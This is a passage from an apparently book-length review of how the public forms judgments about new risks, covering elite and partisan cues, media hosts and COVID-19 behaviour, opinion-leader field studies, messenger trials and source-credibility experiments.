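These results match what Zaller's model predicts when elites agree. They come from the first weeks of the crisis, before its economic costs had mounted. A survey from a single week can't prove that agreement among politicians caused agreement among the public. Canadians of all parties may have been alarmed for the same reasons as their politicians.

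### Two hosts on the same network

Party affiliation can't explain why some Fox News viewers took precautions earlier than others. In early 2020 the two most-watched programmes on American cable news were Tucker Carlson's and Sean Hannity's. They aired one after the other on Fox, drew about four million viewers a day each, and supported Trump's policies. The two programmes had been much alike in 2019. Carlson began warning about the virus in late January, when few other presenters did. Hannity hardly mentioned it for most of February, then played it down and accused Democrats of using it as a political weapon. By mid-March, after Trump had declared a national emergency, Hannity was taking it as seriously as Carlson.

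Bursztyn and colleagues used this divergence as a natural experiment. On 3 April they surveyed 1,045 Republicans aged 55 or over who watched Fox, and asked when they had first changed their behaviour because of the virus, for example by washing their hands more or avoiding large events. Hannity's viewers had done so four to five days later than viewers of other Fox programmes, and Carlson's viewers three to four days earlier. But people who did not want to worry may have chosen Hannity for that reason, and some respondents may have misremembered the date.

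The researchers therefore looked for differences in viewing that had nothing to do with what people thought of the two hosts. Hannity came on after Carlson, and in some places people watched television later in the evening, whatever was on. That habit brought Hannity many more extra viewers where Fox was popular than where it wasn't.

A hypothetical example shows how this helps. In "late" towns, 50 per cent of households have the television on during Carlson's programme and 60 per cent during Hannity's. In "early" towns, these figures are reversed. If Fox gets 10 per cent of the households watching television, Hannity's audience is 1 percentage point larger than Carlson's in a late town (6 per cent of all households against 5) and 1 point smaller in an early town, so the gap differs by 2 points between the towns. If Fox gets 30 per cent, Hannity's audience is 3 points larger in a late town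 and 3 points smaller in an early one, a difference of 6 points.

If people who stay up late simply catch the virus more, late towns should have more deaths than early towns, and the gap should be the same whether or not Fox is popular. If Fox viewers are more vulnerable, towns where Fox is popular should have more deaths whether they are early or late. If Hannity's programme made the difference, the gap between late and early towns should be about three times as large where Fox is popular.

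Bursztyn and colleagues looked for this pattern across American counties. They measured evening viewing habits only among households that were not watching Fox, and Fox's popularity only outside the two hosts' time slots, so that Hannity's local popularity would not affect either measure. They also compared counties within the same state and adjusted for differences such as age, income, health care and voting.

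The study found that where Hannity's audience was larger relative to Carlson's by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between places), 26 per cent more people had died of COVID-19 by 28 March and 38 per cent more by 4 April. The estimate for 11 April was 33 per cent, but it was less certain. The effect on cases began in early March, peaked in the middle of the month and then declined. A simpler comparison of viewing and deaths, which did not rely on evening habits, showed 4 per cent more deaths by 28 March and 9 per cent more by 11 April.

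The statistician Andrew Gelman mocked an early version of the study in *Information or Misinformation During a Pandemic* (2020), describing an imaginary paper in which economists use book sales to prove that following certain law professors on Twitter is bad for your health. He did not consider the parody a serious review, but explained in the comments that many things influence behaviour and that it would take more to convince him that watching Hannity was responsible. One reader objected that the researchers had no data on whether the people who watched Hannity were the ones who fell ill. Another replied that a claim about counties didn't require such data, because a careless viewer can infect neighbours who never watch Fox. Fox News also attacked the study's methods, according to Blaze Media's *Fox News blasts methodology of study*.

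Bursztyn and colleagues' best reply is the timing. The gap between the programmes peaked in mid-February, the gap in viewers' reported behaviour about two weeks later, the effect on cases about two weeks after that, and the effect on deaths last. A permanent difference between counties would not obviously produce this sequence. But if the virus happened to reach some counties earlier, their cases would also pull ahead in early March and lose their lead as other counties caught up. The estimates from evening habits are also several times larger than those from the simpler comparison. The researchers attribute this partly to errors in measuring audiences and partly to the influence of counties with older people. Phone data showed little effect on staying at home, so the explanation depends mostly on precautions such as hand washing, which nobody measured by county. The hosts quite likely affected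 when their viewers took precautions, but how many deaths this caused is much less certain.

The study also poses a problem for the theory of shared-values trust. Both hosts presumably seemed to share their viewers' values, so shared values can explain why viewers trusted them but not why the two audiences behaved differently. Carlson was the more accurate host on this point, but he was not a reliable source in general. He later interviewed a virologist who alleged that the Chinese Communist Party had made the virus as a weapon.

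Viewers turned to opinion programmes for facts as well as entertainment. In December 2020, Bursztyn and colleagues had about 1,000 regular viewers guess a statistic, such as the unemployment rate or the number of COVID-19 cases on a past date, and let them choose a television clip to help. About 75 per cent of Fox viewers and 60 per cent of viewers of the liberal channel MSNBC chose an opinion programme over a news programme. Raising the prize for a correct answer from 10 to 100 dollars made no difference.

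### A president against his own health minister

In Brazil, President Jair Bolsonaro contradicted his health minister and the WHO. While state governments closed schools and restricted gatherings, he called the illness "a little flu" and encouraged people to go out. *More than Words* (Ajzenman, Cavalcanti and Da Mata, 2021) studied what people did after he spoke.

Researchers measured how much of the front pages of four leading Brazilian newspapers covered President Jair Bolsonaro's opposition to social distancing, to find out when he had been most visible. Two events in March 2020 stood out. On 15 March he joined a street demonstration, bumped fists with supporters and took selfies. On the night of 24 March, in an official address that every television and radio station had to broadcast, he said that his "history of athleticism" would protect him from the virus.

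Ajzenman and colleagues used location data from about 60 million phones to calculate the share that stayed within 450 metres of home each day in each of 3,975 municipalities. They called a municipality pro-government if Bolsonaro's share of the vote in the first round of the 2018 election was above the median for its state. Comparing municipalities within states mattered because states set most of the restrictions, and a governor who opposed Bolsonaro might have tightened them in response to his speeches.

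Before the two events, both groups of municipalities followed similar trends. Afterwards, people in pro-government municipalities stayed at home less than people elsewhere, and the difference lasted at least a week. They also spent more by card in shops but not online, which suggests that some were going out to shop and not only to walk. Bolsonaro's other official addresses, in which he did not speak against distancing, had no such effect. About six days after the two events, pharmacy spending and recorded cases rose in pro-government municipalities, though Brazil tested so few people that the case figures are unreliable.

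On average, the rate of staying at home was about 1.1 percentage points lower in pro-government municipalities than in the others. Nationally, the share of phones that stayed near home rose from 25 per cent in February to 53 per cent in early April, so most of the change in behaviour happened despite Bolsonaro. But his vote share was only 14 points higher in pro-government municipalities. If his words influenced only his own voters, their rate of staying at home would have had to fall by about 8 points (1.1 ÷ 0.14) to produce the difference.

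Ajzenman and colleagues point out an important limit of this comparison in a footnote. The gap between pro- and anti-Bolsonaro places would also widen if his opponents reacted to him by staying at home more, in a backlash like the Republican one over climate change. The rise in cases, if it was real, suggests that at least some supporters took more risks, but it can't rule out that opponents took fewer.

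The effect appeared mainly in municipalities with a local television broadcaster, with active Twitter users or with many evangelical Christians, 70 per cent of whom had voted for Bolsonaro. *Populism and health*, another Brazilian study, found more weekly cases and deaths where Bolsonaro had won more votes in 2018, but fewer where the traditional right had done well in 2014. That makes it more likely that Bolsonaro himself contributed to the extra cases and deaths, and less likely that right-wing places were simply more careless.

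### Trust and worry in China

People in China could choose between official media and what others were sharing online, though they had no opposition party or rival news network to follow. *Media, Trust in Government, and Risk Perception of COVID-19* (Xu, 2021) reports a February 2020 online survey in which 1,537 people said how serious they thought the disease was, how likely they, their families and others were to be affected, and how much they trusted the government to deal with it.

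Xu found that people who followed the epidemic closely were more likely to see it as a serious and personal risk, but this link was weaker among those who trusted the government more. Among people who got information from unofficial channels, such as friends or personal social media accounts, following the epidemic was more strongly linked to worry about infection, but not to beliefs about how severe the disease was.

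Xu treats the calmer reaction as a benefit of trust and expects unofficial channels to exaggerate. But in the first weeks those channels were often quicker and more complete than the official ones, so some of the calm may have been false reassurance. Readers can't tell from the survey whether the calm was justified. Xu's team also spread the questionnaire through their own contacts on WeChat, and nearly 70 per cent of the respondents were women. Some people may have hesitated to tell a stranger that they distrusted the Chinese government.

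### Whether first impressions lasted

Some first impressions faded within weeks. The difference in behaviour between Hannity's and Carlson's viewers was largest around 1 March and shrank as Hannity changed his account of the virus. Within about two weeks of the CDC's reversal on masks, two-thirds of Americans said they wore one at least sometimes, even though officials had spent a month telling them not to.

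Other early impressions were harder to replace. In Rafkin and colleagues' experiment, people who remembered the president's first position put less weight on the CDC's later projection. In mid-April, a third of Americans still never wore a mask, and people argued on Twitter into July about whether masks worked. Some of those who didn't wear masks may have still believed the original advice, but others may have refused because masks had become a sign of which party someone supported, which would be a new impression formed after the advice was reversed.

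The evidence fits the idea that people revise a first impression more readily when the source of that impression changes its account, but it can't establish this because so much else changed in March. Hannity's viewers took precautions later than Carlson's, but by then schools were closing, the president had declared an emergency and people were dying. Hannity was also broadcasting the CDC's guidelines by mid-March, so his viewers eventually heard the official advice from him.

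## Field studies of opinion leaders

In the 1940s sociologists proposed that political news usually influences people through someone they already listen to, by which they meant a neighbour or workmate rather than a television host like Hannity. Researchers have since gone into towns, medical practices and villages to find such people and measure what they do.

### Erie County and Decatur

In 1940 Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet went to Erie County, Ohio, to study how a presidential campaign changes people's minds. Fifteen local interviewers followed 2,400 voters from May to October, according to Out of the Question's *Classic Media Studies from the 1930s and '40s (A Sampling)*. Few voters switched parties. Those who changed their minds or decided late often credited conversations more than newspapers or radio.

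Lazarsfeld and colleagues had not planned to study these conversations, but *The People's Choice* (1944) identified opinion leaders by asking people whether they had recently tried to convince anyone of their political ideas and whether anyone had recently asked their advice on a political question. About a fifth answered yes to at least one question, and these people also followed the campaign more closely in the media. If everyone else listens to these leaders, ideas probably pass from the media to leaders and then to the rest. The book offered this "two-step flow" as a hypothesis.

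It was a reasonable guess, but nobody had followed a piece of news from a newspaper to a leader and on to a follower. The researchers did not know whom the leaders had talked to or persuaded. A man who argued about politics with everyone at work would count as a leader even if his colleagues no longer listened to him.

Paul Lazarsfeld and Elihu Katz interviewed more than 700 women in Decatur, Illinois, about shopping, fashion, films and public affairs. When a woman said she had recently changed her mind, they asked who had influenced her and then tried to interview that person too. *Personal Influence* (1955) reported that leaders came from every social class and mostly influenced people like themselves. Young single women often led on fashion and films, while women with large families led on groceries. Being consulted about groceries gave a woman no special influence on public affairs, so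 the study gives little idea of who would lead on a hazard that nobody had discussed before.

Katz and Lazarsfeld's own results suggest that the media could also have influenced people directly to a large extent. In 58 per cent of the changes of opinion on public affairs, the women could remember no personal contact that was involved. The sociologist Todd Gitlin, in *Media Sociology*, objected to the whole approach that grew out of Lazarsfeld's work. Its followers looked for specific, short-term effects on individuals and concluded that the media were not very important in forming public opinion. But a newspaper that spends ten years making a subject seem worth worrying about could have a large effect that a six-month study would miss.

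Lowery and De Fleur, in *Milestones in Mass Communication Research*, write that some of the Erie County findings apply only to the time before television, when most voters identified strongly with a party. The choice was also a familiar one that many voters had made several times before.

Self-reports were a poor guide to who has influence. Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Valente (2011), in *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion*, asked doctors in three American cities how much they influenced their colleagues on a particular disease, and which colleagues they discussed it with or sent patients to. The correlation between doctors' ratings of their own influence and how often colleagues named them was only 0.32, so one measure accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other. The Erie County study, which relied on self-reports, may therefore have counted many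 people as opinion leaders who were only confident.

### The doctors who seemed to copy each other

Prescription records let researchers study influence without relying on people's memories. In the mid-1950s James Coleman, Katz and Herbert Menzel studied how tetracycline, a new antibiotic, spread among 125 doctors in four small Illinois cities. They asked the doctors which colleagues they turned to for advice or discussion, and used the records to find when each doctor had first prescribed the drug. Doctors seemed to start prescribing it after their colleagues did. The study, published as *Medical Innovation* (1966), became the standard example of social contagion, the spread of a new product from person to person.

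The doctors also heard about tetracycline from its manufacturers. *Medical Innovation Revisited* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 2001) found that Lederle, the first company to sell the drug, under the brand name Achromycin, had budgeted for 105 mailings to every doctor in the United States in the first year. Its salesmen also visited doctors everywhere. "We swamped them with Achromycin," one salesman said. When the original researchers asked doctors what had first influenced them to adopt the drug, 57 per cent credited salesmen and 7 per cent credited colleagues.

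If doctors all receive the same advertising, they will start prescribing a drug at around the same time whether or not they talk to each other. Van den Bulte and Lilien quote the sociologist Max Weber's example of people in a street who put up their umbrellas when a shower starts. Someone who saw only the umbrellas might think people were copying each other.

To separate the two explanations, Van den Bulte and Lilien counted pages of antibiotic advertising in three medical magazines. Doctors don't forget an advertisement the moment the month ends, so each month's figure included part of the previous one:

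advertising stock this month = new pages this month + 0.75 × last month's stock

The researchers discounted past advertising by 25 percent a month, so a burst of 100 pages counted as 75 a month later and 56 the month after that. They then estimated what affected the chance that a doctor who had not yet prescribed tetracycline would start in a given month. Without advertising in the model, a doctor whose contacts had all adopted the drug had two to three times the odds of starting as one whose contacts had not. Once they included advertising, none of their four measures of contagion had a statistically significant effect.

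The doctors may still have influenced each other despite this result. The analysis included only 121 doctors, and the new estimates ranged from odds about a third lower to odds 70 per cent higher, so a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected. Van den Bulte and Lilien acknowledge that advertising might mainly make doctors aware of a drug while colleagues help them decide whether to use it, and that their model could miss the colleagues' influence. The original interviews support this to some extent. Only 10 per cent of doctors said they first heard about tetracycline from a colleague, but 28 per cent named a colleague as their last source before adopting it, more than named any other source.

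The analysis is also weaker evidence for advertising than it looks. The advertising figure was the same for every doctor in a given month, so anything else that grew over those months could have produced the same result. Van den Bulte and Lilien did show that the famous evidence for copying was bad. Burt (1987), in *Social Contagion and Innovation*, had already concluded from the same data that contagion was not the dominant factor.

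The same mistake is easy to make with a risk. If a whole street starts to worry about a phone mast in the same week, the shopkeeper may have persuaded his customers, or they may all have read the same leaflet.

### Whether anyone needs to be influential

People could copy each other without a few influential people deciding what everyone ends up believing. In *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*, Watts and Dodds (2007) used computer simulations of 10,000 people to test whether influential people have that much power.

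In their basic model, each person adopts a new opinion once a large enough fraction of the people who influence him have adopted it. One version set this fraction at 18 per cent. Someone with five influencers then changes his mind as soon as one of them does (20 per cent), but someone with six needs two, because one in six is only 17 per cent. An opinion spreads widely only if enough of the easily moved people are connected to each other. It dies out near where it started if people have too few connections, and if they have too many, a single convert is not enough to move most of them.

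Watts and Dodds defined "influentials" as the 10 per cent of people who influence the most others. When the average person influenced three others, an influential directly influenced about six, but influentials started cascades barely larger than those average people started. Almost anyone could set off a large cascade, but only when conditions were right. The opinion mostly spread from one easily influenced person to another.

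Watts and Dodds also tried giving some people far more influence. In one network, the most influential person reached 119 others directly instead of 12. In the most favourable conditions, the influentials set off cascades more than ten times the average size. But cascades were less successful overall than in the more equal network, because the people who were easy to persuade could now pass the opinion on to fewer others.

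Iyengar and colleagues point out that a simulation can only show what is possible under its assumptions. Watts and Dodds had little evidence about how influence is really distributed. Still, their argument is a useful check on stories about new risks, which tend to credit the alarm to the person who spoke first. It also fits Durant and Lindsey's view that the British GM food crisis didn't depend on the letter about Pusztai.

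### Villages and celebrities

A researcher can avoid the umbrella problem by choosing at random who spreads a message. Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2019), in *Using Gossips to Spread Information*, did this in 213 villages in Karnataka, in southern India. In each village they told a few households that anyone who called a free number would win cash or a mobile phone. They chose the households at random in some villages, and in others they told village elders or people whom other villagers had named as good at spreading news.

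The villages with random households averaged 8.1 calls, those with elders 6.9, and those with the nominated "gossips" 11.7. So the people with formal standing did no better than people picked at random, and the villagers knew something about their neighbours that an outsider looking for a leader would have missed. But a village had nearly 200 households, so even the gossips brought in few calls.

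News of a prize is easy to pass on, so the researchers ran a second trial about vaccination in 521 villages in the northern state of Haryana, where many parents had not had their children fully immunised. Over a year, they sent reminders to six people in each village and asked them to tell others about monthly vaccination camps. About 18 children received at least one vaccine at the average camp when the messengers were chosen at random, compared with 23 when the messengers were gossips. This is an increase of 27 per cent, although the paper's abstract gives it as 22 per cent.

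In some of these villages, the researchers had instead asked for people whom others trusted, or people who were both trusted and good at spreading news. Attendance there was between that of the other two groups, and for most vaccines the difference from either group could have been due to chance. These results leave open whether trust helps, but they suggest that an agency looking for messengers shouldn't assume the most trusted person in a village is the best choice.

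Celebrities have much larger audiences, so it is hard to tell whether people respond to the celebrity's endorsement or just to seeing the message. Alatas, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2024), in *Do Celebrity Endorsements Matter?*, separated these effects in Indonesia. According to an earlier version of the paper, *When Celebrities Speak* (2019), 46 celebrities and organisations with a combined 7.8 million followers let the researchers post messages about vaccination from their accounts at random times.

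The trial relied on how Twitter displayed retweets. When a celebrity's follower retweeted a message, the follower's own followers saw the names of the follower and the message's original author. They therefore saw the celebrity's name if the celebrity had written the message, but not if the celebrity had only retweeted it from an ordinary user. This let the researchers compare people who received similar messages through similar routes, with and without a celebrity's name attached.

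People were 72 per cent more likely to like or retweet a message with a celebrity's name on it. About two-thirds of this effect came from the celebrity writing the message rather than passing on someone else's. Citing a medical source reduced retweets by 27 per cent. That is awkward for health agencies, which usually want celebrities to cite them, but retweets don't measure belief. A message that cites a source might reach fewer people but persuade more of those who read it.

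There is some evidence that the campaign also changed beliefs. The researchers surveyed people by phone (2,441 of them, according to J-PAL, a research centre that runs and summarises such trials). Those who had been exposed to more of the messages held fewer false beliefs about vaccination and reported more vaccination among people they knew.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used the same method with experts as the messengers. In 2020 Banerjee, who had won the Nobel prize in economics the year before, recorded short videos about the virus, and he and other researchers texted links to 25 million people in his home state of West Bengal. In areas that received the videos, people reported symptoms to community health workers about twice as often as in areas where the text pointed them to government information instead. Emily Breza and colleagues showed American Facebook users videos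 in which doctors and nurses asked them to stay at home for Thanksgiving and Christmas. People in counties that received more of these ads travelled about one percentage point less before the holidays, and infections were later 3.5 per cent lower in postcodes that received them.

These trials are the closest to a new risk, and they suggest that experts can change the behaviour of people who aren't their neighbours. They don't show that experts do this better than others would, because the Facebook trial compared people who were shown the videos with people who mostly weren't, and the two texts in West Bengal differed in content as well as speaker.

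### Podcasters and other online creators

Many people now get news from individuals who are neither neighbours nor traditional journalists. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 54 per cent of Americans had got news from social media or video sites in the previous week, compared with 50 per cent from television. About a fifth had come across news or commentary from the podcaster Joe Rogan. In Pew Research Center surveys in 2024 and 2025, about a fifth of American adults, and nearly four in ten of those under 30, said they regularly got news from "news influencers", people with large online followings who often discuss current events. Most of the influencers Pew studied in 2024 had never worked for a news organisation.

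Katz and Lazarsfeld defined opinion leaders as people likely to influence "other persons in their immediate environment", so they would not have called podcasters opinion leaders. Watts and Dodds note that this definition excludes newspaper columnists and media personalities, and they thought bloggers with large followings were closer to columnists than to trusted friends. A podcaster can't see that a particular listener looks doubtful and try a different argument, and most listeners never get to ask him anything.

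Creators do fit a looser definition of an opinion leader as someone who can shape an audience's views. They often interpret other people's reporting for their followers, as leaders were supposed to do in the two-step flow. Regular listeners may also feel that they know the host. A listener who then repeats the podcast's argument at work could be an opinion leader in the original sense. Audience figures can't show how often this happens, or how often a creator changes anyone's mind.

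### New risks and familiar choices

Doctors had little to fear from tetracycline when it was new, because it resembled drugs they already used and they could see within days whether it worked. Iyengar and colleagues studied a drug that was less familiar and took longer to judge. It treated a chronic viral infection that could kill. Doctors had to prescribe it for years, with little evidence about which treatment was best in the long run. Over 17 months, 35 per cent of the doctors in their survey prescribed it, compared with 87 per cent for tetracycline.

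Unlike with tetracycline, the evidence for contagion held up after the researchers accounted for how many sales calls each doctor had received and for anything that affected all the doctors in a given month. Doctors were more likely to start using the drug if the colleagues they had named were prescribing a lot of it, with each extra prescription raising the odds by roughly 1 per cent. Having colleagues who had only tried it made no detectable difference. Part of the effect could come from doctors choosing colleagues with similar patients, though the researchers adjusted for how many patients each doctor treated and how much of the older drugs each prescribed.

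Comparing two studies of two drugs gives only weak evidence for a general rule, though it makes sense that people rely on each other more when a choice is dangerous and they can't quickly see how it turned out, as with many new risks. But the doctors were following colleagues who had experience with the drug, and often nobody has that kind of experience with a new hazard. The Indian and Indonesian vaccination trials don't help much here either, because health authorities had settled the message before anyone chose the messengers.

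Field studies therefore provide more evidence about who can spread a settled message than about whom people follow when experts are unsure. Iyengar and colleagues found that doctors who rated themselves highly as leaders were less influenced by their colleagues' prescribing, which is a reason to worry about the second situation. If the same is true outside medicine, some of the people most eager to explain a new risk will be slow to learn from others who know more.

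## Experiments on which sources people believe

Field studies like the one in West Bengal rarely separate the effect of who is speaking from the effect of what they say. Experimenters can do this by giving everyone the same text and changing only the name attached to it.

### Oppenheimer and Pravda

In 1951 very few people could judge whether a practical atomic-powered submarine was possible yet. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale history students an article on the question. Some copies attributed it to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and others to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Five days earlier, in what looked like an unrelated survey, 94 per cent of the students had called Oppenheimer trustworthy and 1 per cent had said the same of *Pravda*.

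The main analysis covers 61 students. Each read four articles, two from trusted sources and two from distrusted ones, for a total of 122 readings of each kind. The other topics were antihistamine drugs, a steel shortage and the future of cinemas. Hovland and Weiss counted how often students moved towards an article's position and subtracted how often they moved away from it. The net change was 23.0 per cent of readings for trusted sources and 6.6 per cent for distrusted ones, or about 28 readings and 8 readings.

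The gap was widest for the submarine, with 36 per cent for Oppenheimer and zero for *Pravda*. On cinemas, a film gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune* magazine. Students may have felt able to judge cinemas for themselves, but with about 30 readings for each source, the difference could easily be chance.

The students learned what distrusted sources such as *Pravda* said, even though they did not believe it. They answered 82 per cent of factual questions correctly after reading articles from those sources and 84 per cent after reading the others.

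Four weeks later the trusted sources had lost their advantage. They had fallen 10.7 points to 12.3, while the distrusted sources had risen 7.4 points to 14.0. Many students could still name the distrusted source when asked, so Hovland and Weiss thought that the students no longer thought of it when the subject came up, but hadn't necessarily forgotten it.

### How credibility wears off

Psychologists argued for decades about whether people come to believe a distrusted source's message more as time passes, which they call the "sleeper effect". *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined 72 data sets and found that agreement with credible sources fell over time by 0.21 standard deviations. Agreement with distrusted sources rose by 0.08, but so did agreement among people who had read no message. On average, then, the distrusted messages did not become more convincing.

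A real rise, of about 0.25, appeared when people were able and motivated to think about the message and learned only afterwards that they should discount it. Roughly the same conditions hold when someone discredits a speaker after the audience has absorbed the argument.

Two of Kumkale and Albarracín's other results may matter more for a new risk. Even messages from distrusted sources immediately moved people 0.19 standard deviations towards the message, compared with people who saw no message. Messages from credible sources persuaded no better than the same messages with no source given. Kumkale and Albarracín presume that readers think a source is credible unless they have a reason to doubt it. If so, people will at first find an anonymous warning about a new hazard nearly as credible as an expert's. The evidence comes mostly from American university students reading a page or two about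 things that hardly affected them, so people reading about a danger to their children might be more careful.

People read a message differently when its topic matters to them. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) gave students either two or six arguments from a likable or an unlikable speaker. Students who expected to discuss the topic later were swayed more by six arguments than by two, while the speaker's likability swayed only those who expected to discuss something else. However, people who can't check any of the arguments may just be counting them.

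The Yale results seem to conflict with the European experiment on GM food, where the source made hardly any difference, probably because many people had already made up their minds. Researchers who later pooled experiments on people with and without existing attitudes found that readers with little ability or motivation to think about a message relied more on the source only if they had no attitude beforehand and couldn't form one from the text. Most people facing a new risk are in this position. The source's influence also faded quickly in those conditions, so an agency that speaks only once, early on, may find that its standing has little effect a month later.

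### Arguing against one's own interest

A distrusted source can persuade people by arguing for something that doesn't benefit it. In 1966 the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had students read an interview with either a criminal or a prosecutor about how much power the courts should have. The criminal persuaded nobody when he argued for weaker courts, but was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones. Textbook accounts of trust, such as Rozenberg Quarterly's *being human chapter 8 persuasion*, still cite the study as evidence that people believe those with nothing to gain.

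It is sensible for people to believe a manufacturer's warnings but give little weight to its reassurances, as an invented example shows. Suppose people think there is a 10 per cent chance that a chemical is dangerous. They believe its manufacturer would admit to a real danger 40 per cent of the time and would wrongly announce one 1 per cent of the time. If the manufacturer announces a danger, the odds rise 40-fold, from 1:9 to 40:9, which is a chance of about 82 per cent. If it says the chemical is safe, the estimate falls only from 10 to about 6 per cent.

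Later experimenters added a neutral source to the comparison. Reluctant sources were more persuasive than biased ones but no more persuasive than neutral ones. Speaking against one's interest apparently helps only by removing the penalty for bias.

A conflict of interest can also make people look harder at the evidence. In *Beware of vested interests*, people read a claim about chocolate milk alongside a table of figures that contradicted it. The speaker was an industry lobbyist, a spokesman for a public health insurer or a university scientist. People interpreted the table better when the lobbyist was promoting the milk than when he was criticising it. There was no such difference for the insurer's spokesman or the scientist. Those who interpreted the table correctly thought the speaker was trying to deceive them only when the lobbyist was promoting the milk. Readers may therefore miss a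 scientist's mistake because they aren't looking for one.

Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs applied the idea to climate change in 2018. They showed Americans corrections of false claims about the scientific consensus and varied the party of the politician making the correction. Corrections from Republicans, who were speaking against their party's usual position, worked best at getting people to acknowledge the consensus, though the effect depended on the reader's own party.

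A single correction in a survey is far from enough to change a party's views. John McCain supported limits on emissions, yet Republican belief in global warming still fell in 2008. Outside an experiment, a speaker who goes against the party line has to compete with everyone who follows it, and the party's supporters may decide that he was never one of them.

### Technologies people had barely heard of

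In a 2009 study of more than 1,800 Americans, published in *Nature Nanotechnology*, Dan Kahan and colleagues examined what happens when people first learn about a technology. They chose nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, because most Americans knew little or nothing about it. One group answered questions about its risks and benefits straight away. The other first read two short paragraphs, one on possible benefits and one on possible risks.

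The researchers also measured people's values on two scales. "Hierarchical individualists" are comfortable with differences in status and want the government to leave people and markets alone, while "egalitarian communitarians" want more equality and more collective responsibility. The two groups gave similar answers when they had no information. Kahan and colleagues estimated that, among people who had read the paragraphs, 86 per cent of hierarchical individualists would think the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 23 per cent of egalitarian communitarians.

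No politician or campaigner had told these people which side to take, so the result supports the idea that publics can split before their leaders do, which is hard to fit into Zaller's model. The gap is between people with distinctive values and leaves out the many in between, so its size may not reflect how divided the public as a whole was.

The study of the vaccine against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cervical cancer, also tested how about 1,500 Americans responded to different messengers. Kahan and colleagues invented several experts and gave each a photograph and a list of made-up publications that hinted at his values. Participants who read unattributed arguments for and against vaccinating schoolgirls were more divided by values than those who read no arguments. The division was larger still when experts who seemed to share participants' values argued for the position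 that people with those values already tended to hold. It was much smaller when the experts swapped positions, so that a traditional-looking expert defended the vaccine and an egalitarian-looking one criticised it.

This experiment is the best experimental support for the theory of shared-values trust, and it avoids circularity because the researchers randomly assigned positions to the experts. But the experts differed in little except their apparent values. Participants couldn't favor an expert who had been right about the last vaccine, so the experiment doesn't test whether a good record would have mattered more than shared values.

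Kahan's group got a similar result with invented scientists who commented on climate change and nuclear waste. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* (Vraga, Myers and colleagues, 2018) summarises the finding that egalitarian communitarians distrusted scientists who called these risks low, while hierarchical individualists showed the reverse pattern. Erik Nisbet and colleagues independently found that liberals lost trust in the scientific community after reading facts about nuclear power and fracking that went against their views, much as conservatives did with climate change and evolution.

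Critics mostly accept that values predict these reactions, but they question Kahan's explanation that people protect their standing in their group by believing what it believes. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand pointed out in 2020 that experiments of this kind usually can't distinguish that motive from ordinary differences in prior belief. Someone who thinks that companies usually hide the dangers of their products will read a balanced paragraph about nanotechnology and reasonably conclude that the dangers are larger than described, even if she doesn't care what her friends think. The psychologist Sander van der Linden has also argued that the value scales overlap with political opinions, so using them to explain political disagreement is close to circular.

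Which explanation is right matters in practice. If people are protecting their membership of a group, a messenger from that group could reassure them. If they have learned to distrust companies, a regulator with real power over companies might do more good than a sympathetic messenger.

In work published in 2011, James Druckman and Toby Bolsen studied opinions on GM food and carbon nanotubes, which are tiny cylinders of carbon with possible uses in energy. They gave people frames, which are arguments that stress one consideration, such as cheaper energy or unknown effects on health. Some frames cited a scientific finding, but this made them hardly any more persuasive. Once people had formed a clear opinion, they tended to read new facts as supporting it.

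So whoever frames a new technology first may gain a lasting advantage without having any evidence. This is a milder version of what Kuran and Sunstein feared from availability cascades, and it can happen without a cascade. Scientists usually wait for more facts before speaking, but that looks risky if people may decide how to interpret those facts before they are available.

### Parties against experts

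Parties give people a much simpler cue than an expert's photograph does. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) uses three American experiments on party cues to test whether language models respond to the same materials in the way people do. In a 2013 experiment by Druckman and colleagues, people read arguments about oil drilling and about legal status for immigrants who had arrived as children. The arguments were the same for everyone, but people moved towards their own party's position, and thought its arguments stronger, only if the researchers had told them that the parties were far apart.

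Bolsen and colleagues (2014) asked people about an American energy law passed in 2007. People who expected to justify their party affiliation agreed with their party more. People asked to justify their opinion instead, which might have made them think harder, held about the same views as people given no prompt. Mullinix (2016) found that it also mattered whether a proposal affected people personally. Pate and colleagues found that none of the ten models they tested gave answers that correlated strongly with people's, which is a reason for caution about using models to save money on participants.

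These experiments all took place in the United States, whose parties are unusually hostile to each other, so their results might not apply elsewhere. Alexandra Flores and colleagues tested this in 2022 with 12,955 people in Brazil, Israel, Italy, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants judged COVID-19 policies attributed to politicians on one side, politicians on the other, both sides together or nonpartisan experts. In every country, people preferred a policy when it was attributed to their own side, and the United States was not exceptionally divided. Policies attributed to experts or to both sides together had wider support.

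This seems to conflict with the history of climate change, where America was the outlier. The simplest explanation is that people in most countries will follow party cues if they get them, and on climate change the British, for example, mostly didn't get them. But Flores and colleagues asked about support for policies, and people can support their own side's policy without changing their minds about how dangerous a virus is.

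The finding about experts also depends on people accepting that the experts are nonpartisan. Participants took the researchers' word for this, but outside an experiment, opponents of a policy have a strong incentive to dispute it, usually by saying that the science is uncertain and that the scientists have an agenda.

In 2015, Bolsen and Druckman tested ways to counter politicised messages about fracking and carbon nanotubes. Evidence from scientists raised support for the technologies, and the politicised messages lowered it. Pate and colleagues report that support recovered when the researchers warned people about the messages, corrected them or encouraged people to be accurate. Encouraging accuracy had no effect in the study of the energy law, possibly because that study gave people no scientific consensus to be accurate about.

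The same gap limits how useful the defences are for a new risk. A correction works by telling people that scientists agree, but scientists may not yet agree about a new risk. A warning is more adaptable, but it has to come from someone the audience doesn't already see as politically motivated. A warning could also protect a consensus that is wrong.

### What scientists lose by speaking

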